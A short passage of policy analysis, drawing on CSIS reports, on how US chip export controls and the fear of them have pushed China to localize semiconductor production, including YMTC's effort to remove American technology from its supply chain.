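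China has also advanced quickly where controls were weak or absent. CSIS points to solar cells and electric cars, where foreign companies helped build up Chinese suppliers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese capacity for older types of chip grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. The controls mostly do not cover these chips, although some Chinese buyers have switched to local ones because they fear new restrictions.

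Fear of export controls can have some of the same effects as the controls themselves. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, although according to CSIS no significant American export controls applied to it at the time. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign. Chinese companies that have already paid for such efforts are unlikely to abandon them if Washington relaxes a rule that it could later restore.
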